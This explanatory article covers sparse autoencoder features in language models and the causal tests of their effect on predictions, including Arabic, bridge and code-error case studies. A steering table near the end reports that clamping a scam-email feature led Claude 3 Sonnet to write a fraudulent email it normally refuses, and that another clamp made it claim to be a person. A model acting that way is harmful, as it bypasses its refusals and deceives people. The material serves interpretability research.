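# Sparse autoencoder features and the tests of their causal role in next-token prediction

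## Dictionary features and the kinds of evidence that they matter

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rebuild a larger network's internal activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. When the larger network is a language model, many of these entries, known as features, are active on text with a recognisable theme, such as Arabic script, California or a bug in a piece of code. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2023) gave early demonstrations on small language models. The literature has grown quickly since, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies.

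A feature that is active on text about California may have no effect on what the model predicts. To test for an effect, researchers change the feature's activation while the model runs and measure any change in the next-token prediction.

### From text to next-token probabilities

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For every token in the vocabulary it computes a score, the logit, for how well that token would continue the text. The softmax function then turns the logits $\ell_1, \ell_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

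$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

Only differences between logits matter here, since adding the same amount to all of them leaves every probability where it was.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first replaces each token with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which starts the residual stream at that position. Each layer reads the stream and adds its output to it. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and the MLP (a feed-forward network) processes each position separately. The stream is therefore a running sum of earlier layers' outputs, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) cites as one reason for training SAEs on it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an output matrix to get the logits.

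The hidden units of an MLP are called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector by the result and adds it to the stream.

### Superposition

Some neurons in a language model have one clear role, but many don't, so neurons are less suitable units for explaining the model than they first appear. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a single neuron is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic.

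The superposition hypothesis offers an explanation. Suppose a layer has $d$ neurons, but many more than $d$ properties of text are useful to the model. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that, by the pigeonhole principle, the properties cannot each have their own neuron. According to the hypothesis, the model instead assigns each property a direction, a particular combination of neuron activations, and these directions overlap slightly. Only $d$ directions can be exactly perpendicular in $d$ dimensions, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with $d$. Because the directions overlap, the presence of one property slightly distorts the readings along others. The model can tolerate this interference if few properties are present at once.

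In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated superposition in small networks trained to pass five features of unequal importance through two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at strength 1 causes a false reading of about 0.31 on each neighbour. The false reading on each of the two far directions is about −0.81, which a ReLU sets to zero.

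So superposition can happen, though Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of their result applies to real networks. Neurons can also become mixed without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires in one context, the model can predict that context's token with certainty, but in the other three it can only give each of their tokens a probability of 1/3. The average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires in two contexts, the model gives each of two tokens a probability of 1/2 in every context, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training favours the mixed neuron because its loss is lower.

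An MLP layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which can encourage features to align with individual neurons. The residual stream has no such function, and its individual coordinates have no special status, so researchers have to find the meaningful directions there by other means.

### The sparse autoencoder

Let $x$ be the activation vector at one token, from an MLP layer or from the residual stream. The SAE computes an activation for each feature $i$ in its dictionary and then rebuilds $x$ from them:

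$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The encoder vector $w_i$ and the offset $c_i$ determine when the feature is active. The feature activation $f_i(x)$ is zero or positive and says how strongly the feature is present. The decoder vector $d_i$ is the direction the feature adds, $b$ is a constant vector shared by all tokens, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the vectors and offsets to minimise, on average over many tokens,

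$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the activations, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Researchers usually fix the length of the decoder vectors at one or include their length in the penalty. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking all the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate, without changing the reconstruction or which features are active.

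Dictionaries are much larger than the layers they describe. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to about 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with fewer than 300 features active on an average token.

The penalty also shrinks the activations of features that should be strong, and later designs try to avoid this. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations at each token. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained them on OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature and set activations below it to zero. Transcoders are built like SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input, which lets researchers link features into circuits.

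### Labels

Training produces numbered features without names. To name one, a person reads its top-activating examples, the snippets of text on which it is most strongly active, and guesses what they have in common. When there are thousands of features, researchers use a language model instead. Cunningham and colleagues used a procedure that Bills and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2023. They gave a language model text on which a feature was active and had it write a description, then had it use that description to predict the feature's activation on other samples. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Among the first five features in one of their dictionaries, a label about the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, one about legal terms and court cases scored 0.19, and one about actions performed by a subject or object scored −0.11.

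Top-activating examples can make a feature look more interpretable than it is. Many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning at their strongest activations but have mixed meanings at weaker ones, so Bricken and colleagues sampled from the whole activation range. One of them scored neurons and features for interpretability on a scale up to 14, without knowing which samples came from which. The median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for features.

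A feature's label can fail on specificity, if the feature is active when the labeled concept is absent, or on sensitivity, if the feature is inactive when the concept is present. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" got a high score because the word is present whenever the feature is active. The feature is inactive for most occurrences of "stop", but this barely affected the score.

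Even a perfect label would only describe when a feature is active. The SAE's loss depends only on the activations, not on what later layers do with them, so a feature could track a pattern in the text that the model never uses for its predictions. Because effects on the output play no part in training the dictionary, Bricken and colleagues treat them as an independent check on it.

Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, looked for features that predict when two of Google's Gemma 3 models will get a multiple-choice question wrong, and found them across eight datasets. They discarded features tied to the prompt's format and edited the rest. These edits moved the margin between right and wrong answers more than edits to randomly chosen active features did, but they rarely changed the answer. The direction of their effect also varied with the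 prompt's format and the order of the options.

### Ablation, steering, patching and attribution

Three of the standard tests are versions of one edit. The experimenter runs the model up to the layer in question, replaces the feature's activation $f_i(x)$ with another value $f_i'$, and lets the model finish:

$$x' = x + \big(f_i' - f_i(x)\big)\, d_i$$

Ablation sets a feature's activation to zero. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that is active on apostrophes. When they ablated it, the logit that fell the most was for "s", the token that follows the apostrophe in "let's" and in possessives.

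Removing a feature can lower a token's logit and therefore its probability. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2.4, 0 and 0. The first token's probability is $e^{2.4}/(e^{2.4}+2)$, or about 0.85. Suppose also that one feature has activation 3 and a logit weight of 0.8 for the first token. The logit weight is the amount by which one unit of the feature changes a token's logit along the direct path to the output, ignoring effects through later layers. For a feature in the residual stream, it is roughly the dot product of $d_i$ with the token's column in the output matrix. This is approximate because the model rescales the stream just before that step. The feature contributes $3 \times 0.8 = 2.4$ to the first token's logit, which is its whole lead over the other two. Without the feature, all three logits are zero and the first token's probability drops to 0.33.

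Steering sets a feature's activation to a value the experimenter chooses, higher or lower than normal. Holding it at a fixed value is called clamping. The results can contradict the feature's label. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered features whose top examples suggested disclaimers about being an AI. One model adopted a contemplative voice, and another adopted a collective "we".

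In activation patching, the new value comes from a second prompt, and the choice of that prompt determines what the test measures. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, while patching in activations from the Italian version of the original prompt shows where it handles the language. Zeroing a component would disturb the handling of both the landmark and the language.

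All three tests need a separate run of the model for each feature. Attribution avoids this by using the gradient of a logit with respect to the activations to estimate the effect of ablating each feature, for all features at once. The estimate is linear, and its accuracy depends on the quantity being estimated and the layer. In the three-token example, it correctly estimates the change in the logit, 2.4. For the probability, it would predict a fall of 0.31 when the real fall is 0.51, because the softmax curve is flatter at the starting probability of 0.85 than over the rest of the fall. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) reports correlations above 0.999 between estimated and true patching effects for SAE features in two layers of GPT-2 Small, on a single task. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) also found the estimates mostly accurate in another small model,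 but too low in its earliest layers. Researchers therefore tend to use attribution to list candidates and ablation to check them.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablation tests whether a feature is necessary for a prediction, and adding the feature where it was absent tests whether it is sufficient. In the three-token example it is both, since raising its activation from 0 to 3 brings the probability back from 0.33 to 0.85. In real models, a feature is seldom both. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with logic gates. If a prediction requires both A and B (an AND gate), removing either one ruins it, but restoring only one does nothing. If either A or B is enough (an OR gate), restoring one works, but removing one has no visible effect.

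The either-or case is a problem for ablation because language models contain backup components that activate when the usual ones fail. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup restored about 70% of the lost contribution. With a backup of that size in the three-token example, ablation would lower the logit by only 0.72 and the probability from 0.85 to 0.73, so the feature would look far less important than it normally is. Features can also compensate for one another. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features together, the model's output on unrelated tasks collapsed into placeholder text, but suppressing any one of them at the same strength left those tasks intact.

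Evidence of sufficiency can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues recount a case from Makelov and colleagues (2024) in which the patched direction combines a part that tracks the concept but has no connection to the output with a part that can change the output but is normally inactive. The patch carries the signal from the first part to the second, which changes the answer through a route that the model does not use without the patch.

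### The reconstruction error

No SAE rebuilds its input exactly. The difference, $e = x - \hat{x}$, is the reconstruction error, and it can greatly affect the model's output. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained on the 70-million-parameter model Pythia-70M, the error made up 1–15% of the variance in the activations, yet removing it from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the output of a 16-million-feature SAE, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the damage with that of deleting the activations altogether, but almost any reconstruction does well by that comparison.

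In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) could predict about half of the error from the original activation with a linear formula, so the error isn't random noise either.

A careless ablation takes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, subtracts the feature, and passes the result on in place of $x$. This deletes $e$ as well, and the feature gets the blame for both losses. Suppose the first token's logit is 3.4, with 2.4 from the feature and 1.0 from something the SAE failed to capture. The careless version cuts the probability from 0.94 to 0.33. The careful one adds the error back, so that the model receives

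$$x' = \hat{x} - f_i(x)\, d_i + e = x - f_i(x)\, d_i$$

and the probability falls only to 0.58. Templeton and colleagues likewise left the error term unchanged when they steered Claude 3 Sonnet.

This isolates the edit, but Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that the edited activation may still be unlike anything the model normally produces, and unusual activations can disrupt its output whatever the feature means. The remedy is a matched control, a feature of similar size or activity that should have no bearing on the token in question. If removing the original feature lowers the first token's logit by 2.4 and removing the control lowers it by 2.2, most of the drop came from the disturbance rather than from what the feature represents.

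## An Arabic-script feature in a one-layer model

*Towards Monosemanticity*, published by Anthropic in October 2023, contains one of the earliest thorough examinations of a single feature. Bricken and colleagues named the feature A/1/3450, for model A, dictionary 1, entry 3450. It is active on Arabic, Farsi and Urdu text, which all use the Arabic script. The researchers first checked when the feature is active, then worked out which tokens it should make more likely, and finally changed its activation to see whether the model's predictions changed as expected.

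The model has one attention block followed by one MLP with 512 ReLU neurons, and its residual stream has 128 dimensions. The team trained it on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. They then ran 40 million passages through it, recorded the MLP's activations at 250 positions in each, and trained the SAE on about 8 billion of these activation vectors. The dictionary they studied most closely has 4,096 features, eight for every neuron. Of these, 168 were never active in 100 million tokens and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million, so the team excluded both groups from its wider analyses.

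A one-layer model takes little compute to train, and a feature's effect on the model's logits is easy to calculate. Arabic script was also a convenient choice because a simple program can recognise it, whereas text about fantasy games, the subject of another feature, is hard to identify with simple rules. Bricken and colleagues say they cherry-picked the features they examined this closely for being easy to recognise in this way.

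### When the feature is active

To check the label on millions of tokens, they needed a score that a computer could calculate, which they call a proxy. For a string of text $s$, the proxy compares how probable the string is in Arabic script with how probable it is in the training data as a whole:

$$\log\frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic})}{P(s)} = \log\frac{P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

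The two sides are equal by Bayes' rule. The right-hand side is easy to estimate because Arabic characters have their own ranges in Unicode, the standard numbering of characters. The researchers set $P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)$ to 1 if every character in the string lies in those ranges, and to $10^{-10}$ otherwise. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, so a wholly Arabic string scores about 6.6 and a string with any non-Arabic character about −16.4. For tokens that are only fragments of a character, the researchers counted how often the fragment occurs in Arabic text. Since the feature may also depend on earlier tokens, they gave each token the highest score of any string that ends with it.

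By this measure, 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active are in Arabic script, more than 600 times the share in the training data. That figure rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5.

Bricken's doctoral thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (2025), which reprints the study, offers three explanations for the weak activations on other text. First, the proxy may be inaccurate, since it doesn't count a line break or a punctuation mark inside an Arabic passage as Arabic. Second, the model may be uncertain, because a weak activation may reflect weak evidence, and a one-layer model that often receives letters in pieces will sometimes get the script wrong. Third, the dictionary may be too small, so that patterns without a feature of their own weakly activate many others. Only the third explanation would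 mean that the feature itself is a mixture. Whichever is right, Arabic script accounts for most of the feature's summed activation strength, and strong activations affect the predictions more than weak ones.

A/1/3450 is less sensitive than it is specific. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activation and the proxy is 0.74, which reflects both specificity and sensitivity. In a random sample of Arabic text, the feature was inactive on five occurrences of the prefix "al-" ("the"). Another Arabic feature, A/1/3134, was active in exactly those places. The tokenizer also splits many Arabic letters into two tokens, one for each byte of the letter's computer code. A/1/3450 is usually active only on the second token, and a different feature, A/1/3399, is active on the first.

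This division makes sense because the model should predict the start of a new letter after a complete one, but the second half of a letter after the first half. Bricken and colleagues found the same arrangement in other scripts. One Hebrew feature, for example, is active on the byte that begins most Hebrew letters and predicts the bytes that complete them. "Arabic script" is therefore too broad a label for A/1/3450. The feature covers only some positions in Arabic text, so removing it won't remove everything the model has learned about the script.

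No single neuron responds specifically to Arabic script, since the neuron that most closely matches the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages. A second model, trained from a different random initialization, has a feature that closely matches this one.

### From the decoder vector to the vocabulary

The first check on whether the model uses the feature needs no text at all. It follows the decoder vector through the model's fixed weights to the vocabulary:

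$$\text{logit weights of feature } i = d_i\, W_{\text{out}}\, \pi\, L\, W_U$$

This SAE takes the MLP's neuron activations as input, so $d_i$ has 512 numbers, one per neuron. The MLP's output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ converts it into a direction in the 128-dimensional residual stream. The next two matrices approximate layer normalisation, the rescaling that the model applies just before the output. $\pi$ subtracts the mean, and $L$ multiplies each coordinate by a fixed factor. The output matrix $W_U$ then gives one number, the feature's logit weight, for each token in the vocabulary. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the predicted probabilities, so the researchers shifted each feature's logit weights to make their median zero.

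For A/1/3450, most tokens have weights close to zero, but a much smaller group forms a second peak at much higher weights. This group consists of Arabic characters and tokens that form parts of them, especially `\xd8` and `\xd9`, the bytes that begin many Arabic letters. These tokens match the text on which the feature is active, which is independent evidence that the model uses the feature.

The large peak around zero is wide, so the feature slightly promotes or suppresses thousands of tokens unrelated to Arabic. In the informal note *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) attribute this to superposition. The feature reaches the vocabulary through 512 neurons and then only 128 dimensions, so the model can't set the connection between every feature and every token independently. Setting the useful connections correctly creates small accidental ones elsewhere.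 They trained a toy network that squeezes 100 features through 20 dimensions, and its weights formed a similar pattern, with a central hump of connections that did nothing to reduce the loss and a separate group that reduced it.

Bricken and colleagues list three ways logit weights could exaggerate a feature's role. The weights might be too small to matter once multiplied by realistic activations. The feature might be active only where other parts of the model have already made the same tokens extremely unlikely. Or the approximation of layer normalisation might be poor.

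A feature that raises a token's logit can have almost no effect on the model's prediction if competing parts of the model make that token very unlikely. For example, if a feature adds 2 to the logit of a token with probability 0.2, the probability rises to 0.65. If the token's probability was 0.0001, the same addition raises it only to about 0.0007.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found such cases in a new one-layer transformer. They estimated how much each connection alters the output and whether removing it raises or lowers the loss. A feature for Chinese text behaved as the Arabic case would suggest. Its largest logit weights pointed to a Chinese full stop and to bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these connections improved the predictions. Another feature is mainly active at the ends of words in European languages,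 especially French. Its largest weights pointed to Arabic-script tokens, but those connections had little effect on the output and, on balance, made the predictions worse. Someone labelling this feature from its logit weights alone would have called it an Arabic feature.

To look beyond the hand-picked cases, Bricken and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude a written label for each feature and asked it whether particular tokens were plausible continuations. Half the tokens had high logit weights for the feature and half were random. Claude was right 74% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The labels made the test a little easier because a Claude model had written them after being shown each feature's ten highest-weighted tokens. The high-weight tokens in the test were the next fifty.

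### Ablation and clamping

To measure the effect of A/1/3450 on real text, the researchers ablated it at every position in a passage, leaving the reconstruction error in place, and recorded the change in the log-probability of each actual next token.

In one short passage, the feature was active on every token. Ablating it made all the Arabic tokens less likely and the full stop more likely. The effects were similar but smaller in passages where the feature was about half as strong. In all these examples, the only tokens that ablation made more likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts.

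The harm to punctuation is expected, because under the softmax, raising one token's logit lowers the probability of every other token. Suppose an Arabic letter and a full stop are the only plausible next tokens, and they are equally likely without the feature. If the feature adds 2 to the letter's logit, the full stop's probability drops from 0.50 to 0.12, even though its own logit hasn't changed. In Arabic text, this shift improves prediction on most tokens but worsens it at the end of a sentence.

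For the opposite test, Bricken et al. gave the model the prompt "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", which it would normally continue predictably, and clamped the feature at its highest observed value. The model then produced Arabic text. Since the prompt contains no Arabic, the feature is sufficient to cause Arabic output, at least at that extreme strength.

Ablation and clamping add less independent evidence in a one-layer model than in a larger one, because the change in each logit is close to the change in activation multiplied by the logit weight. A feature with large weights for Arabic tokens will therefore almost inevitably produce Arabic when clamped high enough. Ablation is more informative than clamping because it uses natural activations in natural text, where other parts of the model also raise and lower token logits. This means it addresses the worries about small weights and competing features.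 It also checks the approximation, because the model applies its real layer normalisation during the test.

Bricken and colleagues show the ablation effects as coloured underlines on individual passages. The underlines make it easy to see which tokens change, but they don't give the feature's average effect on Arabic compared with other text.

### DNA and base64

The same checks on other features show that the results depend on the proxy. Feature A/1/2937 is active on DNA sequences, which are long runs of the letters A, T, C and G. Its proxy treats DNA as a random string in which each of the four letters has probability 1/4. Because a token such as "CAT" is also an ordinary word, the researchers always scored at least two tokens together. The proxy's correlation with the feature is 0.8, higher than for Arabic, and the tokens with the highest logit weights are fragments such as "AGT" and "GCC".

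Most of the disagreements they inspected were failures of the proxy. For example, the proxy excludes "TGG AGT" because it contains a space. The feature is also active on the punctuation in "5'-TCT", just before the sequence begins. That punctuation isn't DNA, but DNA normally follows it, and ablating the feature makes the model worse at predicting the next letters. The activation is therefore correct as a contribution to next-token prediction, although a strict description of the input would count it as an error.

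Base64 is a way of writing computer data as text with 64 characters (upper- and lowercase letters, digits, "+" and "/"). The strings that identify YouTube videos look like this. The feature A/1/2357 is highly specific to such strings, yet its correlation with the proxy is only 0.38. Bricken and colleagues attribute the low correlation mainly to the proxy, which gives each of the 64 characters a probability of 1/64. Any two-character base64 token therefore has a probability of 1/4,096, and it gets a positive score whenever it is rarer than that in the training data. If "A3" makes up one token in 100,000, it appears to be about 24 times more likely in base64 than in ordinary text.

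Many strings that aren't base64 pass this test. Hexadecimal numbers, which use only digits and the letters A to F, score high, but the model's dictionary has a separate feature for them. Other features also fire in place of the base64 feature on some base64 text, including single digits. A low correlation can therefore come from a bad proxy, a concept shared among several features, or a bad feature.

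The logit weights for base64 are also harder to interpret. Arabic tokens form a separate peak because they rarely occur outside Arabic script. A token such as "fr" occurs in base64 but is also an abbreviation for French, so the base64 feature should raise its logit only slightly. The useful weights therefore overlap with the accidental ones. Olah and colleagues consider this overlap a critical part of the problem with interference, because it rules out simply ignoring all small weights.

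### The share of the loss recovered

A handful of well-behaved features could sit in a dictionary that misses most of what the MLP does. To measure the whole dictionary, Bricken and colleagues compared the model's loss in three conditions: with its normal MLP activations, with the SAE's reconstruction in their place, and with the activations set to zero. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the token that actually comes next. The share recovered is

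$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{normal}}}$$

The 4,096-feature dictionary recovers 79%, so substituting its reconstruction causes 21% of the increase in loss that deleting the MLP's activations would cause. The largest dictionary, with 131,072 features, recovers 94.5%. Both figures concern only the MLP's contribution, because the attention block and the direct path from the current token stay intact in all three conditions.

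The researchers advise taking these numbers "with a significant grain of salt". They expect the remaining loss to depend on a long tail of rare features, so each further percentage point recovered would require more features than the last. The share of the loss recovered also doesn't equal the share explained, because the reconstruction uses every feature in the dictionary, including ones nobody can interpret and weak activations that don't fit a feature's label.

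The comparison with a deleted MLP also inflates the percentage, as it did for the GPT-4 dictionary of Gao and colleagues. In an appendix, Bricken and colleagues call the percentage an overestimate and report that a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP can reach similarly high values.

A stricter test would replace each feature's activation with a language model's prediction from the feature's written label, so that the test counts only what the labels explain. "Towards Monosemanticity" estimated that doing this for 100,000 features on one passage of 4,096 tokens would cost between $12,500 and $25,000 at 2023 prices.

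### One layer compared with many

The relation between activation and effect is simple because of where the MLP sits in this model. After the MLP's neurons, only two matrix multiplications remain, with layer normalisation between them. Matrix multiplication is linear, so doubling a feature's activation doubles its contribution to every logit, apart from the rescaling by layer normalisation, and the contributions of different features add up. No attention block follows the MLP, so a feature at one position can affect only the token predicted from that position.

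In a deep model, a feature in an early layer also acts through later layers. For example, a later neuron might subtract 2 from the feature's activation and replace any negative result with zero, so the feature would have an effect through this neuron only when its activation exceeds 2. The feature's logit weights leave out this effect. Later attention blocks can also carry the feature's influence to other positions.

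Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that their argument that larger activations have larger effects is strong only for the one-layer model. In deeper models, they say, this must hold for small enough activations, but beyond that they rely on conjecture and heuristic arguments. They add that the one-layer model's linear path to the logits makes its features more likely to be directions, so the results are less likely to carry over to deeper models. They were somewhat reassured that other researchers had already found interpretable features in models with several layers.

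In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) later used somewhat different methods to find language features with selective effects in much larger models, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They studied ten languages, including Arabic. A proxy based on characters can't distinguish French from Spanish, so they used translations of the same sentences. For each language, they looked for features whose average activation was much higher in that language than in the other nine. Since the sentences had the same meanings, the difference had to come mostly from the language.

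They then removed the two highest-ranked features for a language from one layer at a time. This edit is more drastic than ordinary ablation because it removes everything in the residual stream along each feature's direction, including what other features contributed. The loss rose much more on text in the chosen language than on text in the others, an average comparison that the 2023 study didn't report. But the size of the effect varied greatly from layer to layer.

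In some layers, removing two French features together raised the loss on French text by more than the sum of their separate effects. Deng and colleagues interpret this as synergy between the features. But the softmax can produce the same result in a model that is otherwise linear, so it needn't mean that later layers combine the features. Suppose two features each add 1.2 to the correct token's logit, and the only two other tokens have logits of zero. Removing either feature raises the loss by 0.30, but removing both raises it by 0.93.

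*LangFIR* (2026) applied the same kind of ablation to Llama 3.1 8B, with features chosen by a different method, and found that the loss again rose almost exclusively in the target language. The effects were generally larger in later layers. But for English, the loss showed almost no change in most layers, possibly because the model's representation of English is hard to separate from general concepts.

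## Steering Claude 3 Sonnet with bridge and code-error features

The 2023 study left open whether SAEs would work on a large model, whose features might represent more than scripts and data formats. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They found features for abstract properties, such as bugs in code, and tested many of them by steering.

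Anthropic researchers trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In a sample of 10 million tokens, 65% of the features in the largest SAE were never active, compared with about 2% in the smallest. The SAEs' training data contained no images and none of the user-assistant dialogues on which Anthropic had fine-tuned the model.

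### The Golden Gate Bridge

Feature 34M/31164353, an entry in the largest dictionary, is most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Unicode ranges can identify Arabic script but not a topic like this, so the researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade the text. For each of about 1,000 activations, Opus compared the text with the feature's description and gave it a score:

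| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The description is irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | It is only vaguely related to the passage, or not related near the highlighted text |
| 2 | It is loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to the words around it |
| 3 | It cleanly fits the highlighted text |

Text that strongly activated the feature matched the description closely. Weaker activations also occurred on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments.

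The rubric measures only specificity. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity harder to measure because they had no unbiased way to generate text about a concept. As a basic check, they gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every language they tried. It also activates on images of the bridge.

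*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a LessWrong post, objects that the bridge feature's name describes only its strongest activations. By Anthropic's own scores, the text at a median activation is irrelevant to the bridge. One reader replied that strong activations matter more to the model's predictions, and suggested weighting each activation by its strength. For example, if a feature has activation 1 on 900 unrelated tokens and activation 20 on 100 tokens about the bridge, the unrelated tokens make up 90% of the activations by count but only 31% when weighted by strength.

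The researchers steered the model by clamping a feature at every token position to a multiple of its maximum activation in the SAE's training data. With the bridge feature clamped to 10 times its maximum, the model identified itself as the Golden Gate Bridge and described its physical form, including its orange colour and suspension cables.

A few days later, Anthropic put a version of the model online for 24 hours with the bridge feature turned up, as described in *Golden Gate Claude*. When users asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When they asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The bridge came up in replies to most questions, relevant or not, as one would expect from an edit applied regardless of the text's subject.

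### Errors in code

The code-error feature, 1M/1013764, took more work to label. The researchers first saw it respond to a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a short Python function for adding two numbers. It could have been a feature for Python errors, for typos in general or for typos in code.

The code-error feature was active on the misspelling "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, so it isn't specific to Python. It was inactive when "rihgt" appeared in English walking directions, so it doesn't detect typos in general. It was also active on code without typos, including a division by zero and a function call to repeat a word −1 times. In the SAE's training data, it was active on array overflows, false assertions such as `1==2` and attempts to write to a null pointer. Templeton and colleagues concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code, though they suspect that other features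 represent other kinds.

To test whether the feature also affects the output, the researchers steered it in both directions. The first prompt was a Python session with a correct addition function and the call `add(1, 2)`. With the feature clamped at 3 times its maximum, the model generated a false error message stating that Python can't add two integers.

The second prompt contained the misspelled variable, and the model normally predicts Python's error message. With the feature clamped at −5 times its maximum, it predicted 3, the result the code would have given without the bug. When the researchers added `>>>`, which signals a new line of code, to the end of the prompt, the model rewrote the function with the spelling corrected.

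A feature that only promoted the vocabulary of error messages could explain the first two results. Turning it up would produce an error message, and turning it down would leave 3 as the obvious alternative. The rewritten function is harder to explain this way, because the model had to replace the misspelled name instead of copying it. The researchers caution, though, that this result depends on the details of the prompt.

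The negative clamp is also much stronger than an ablation. The encoder never produces negative activations, so a negative clamp gives the decoder vector a negative coefficient, which no input can do through the SAE. If the feature normally activated at half its maximum on the bug, ablation would lower its activation by 0.5 times the maximum, while the clamp would lower it by 5.5 times the maximum. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the model needs this feature to predict the error.

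### Addition and other features

Feature 1M/697189 is active on the names of functions that add numbers. It is also active on a function that merely calls one that adds, but not on a function that calls one that multiplies. Given code that multiplies 1 by 2 and asked for the output, the model normally answered 2. With the addition feature clamped at 5 times its maximum, it answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

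Clamping this feature changed the result of a calculation as well as the topic of the reply. There is also some evidence from unsteered text, where the feature had one of the ten strongest attributions when the model had to run code containing an addition function.

Templeton and colleagues report similar effects for many other features, including these:

| Feature | Clamp (× maximum) | Normal response | Steered response |
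|---|---:|---|---|
| Transit infrastructure | 5 | Suggests walking to a nearby shop | Suggests walking across the bridge |
| Scam emails | 10 | Refuses to write an email asking for money | Writes one asking for $1,000,000 |
| Dialogue assistants | −2 | Says it is an AI | Says it is a person |
| Internal conflicts | 2 | Claims to have forgotten a word on request | Gives the word and explains that it can't forget |

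The researchers also compared features with directions built without an SAE, which they computed by subtracting the average activation on text without a concept from the average on text with it. They tested seven concepts, using only one or two examples of each kind of text. The simpler directions worked about as well as features for two concepts and failed for five. So steering in a roughly relevant direction isn't always enough, but the comparison favours features because the researchers chose only concepts for which feature steering had already worked.

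### Effects outside the natural range

The researchers labeled each feature using only the text that activates it, then often steered the feature in text where it was inactive. A wrong label could easily have failed this test, so the successes are evidence that the labels are informative about the features' effects.

Steering can also reveal effects that ablation misses. In a preliminary check for *Many Are My Names* (2026), ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour associated with it, perhaps because other features compensated. Strengthening the feature can still produce the behaviour.

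Templeton and colleagues typically had to clamp features outside their observed range to get interesting results. They suspect this was because they changed one feature without changing the related features that are usually active with it. When they clamped a feature to about 100 times its observed maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

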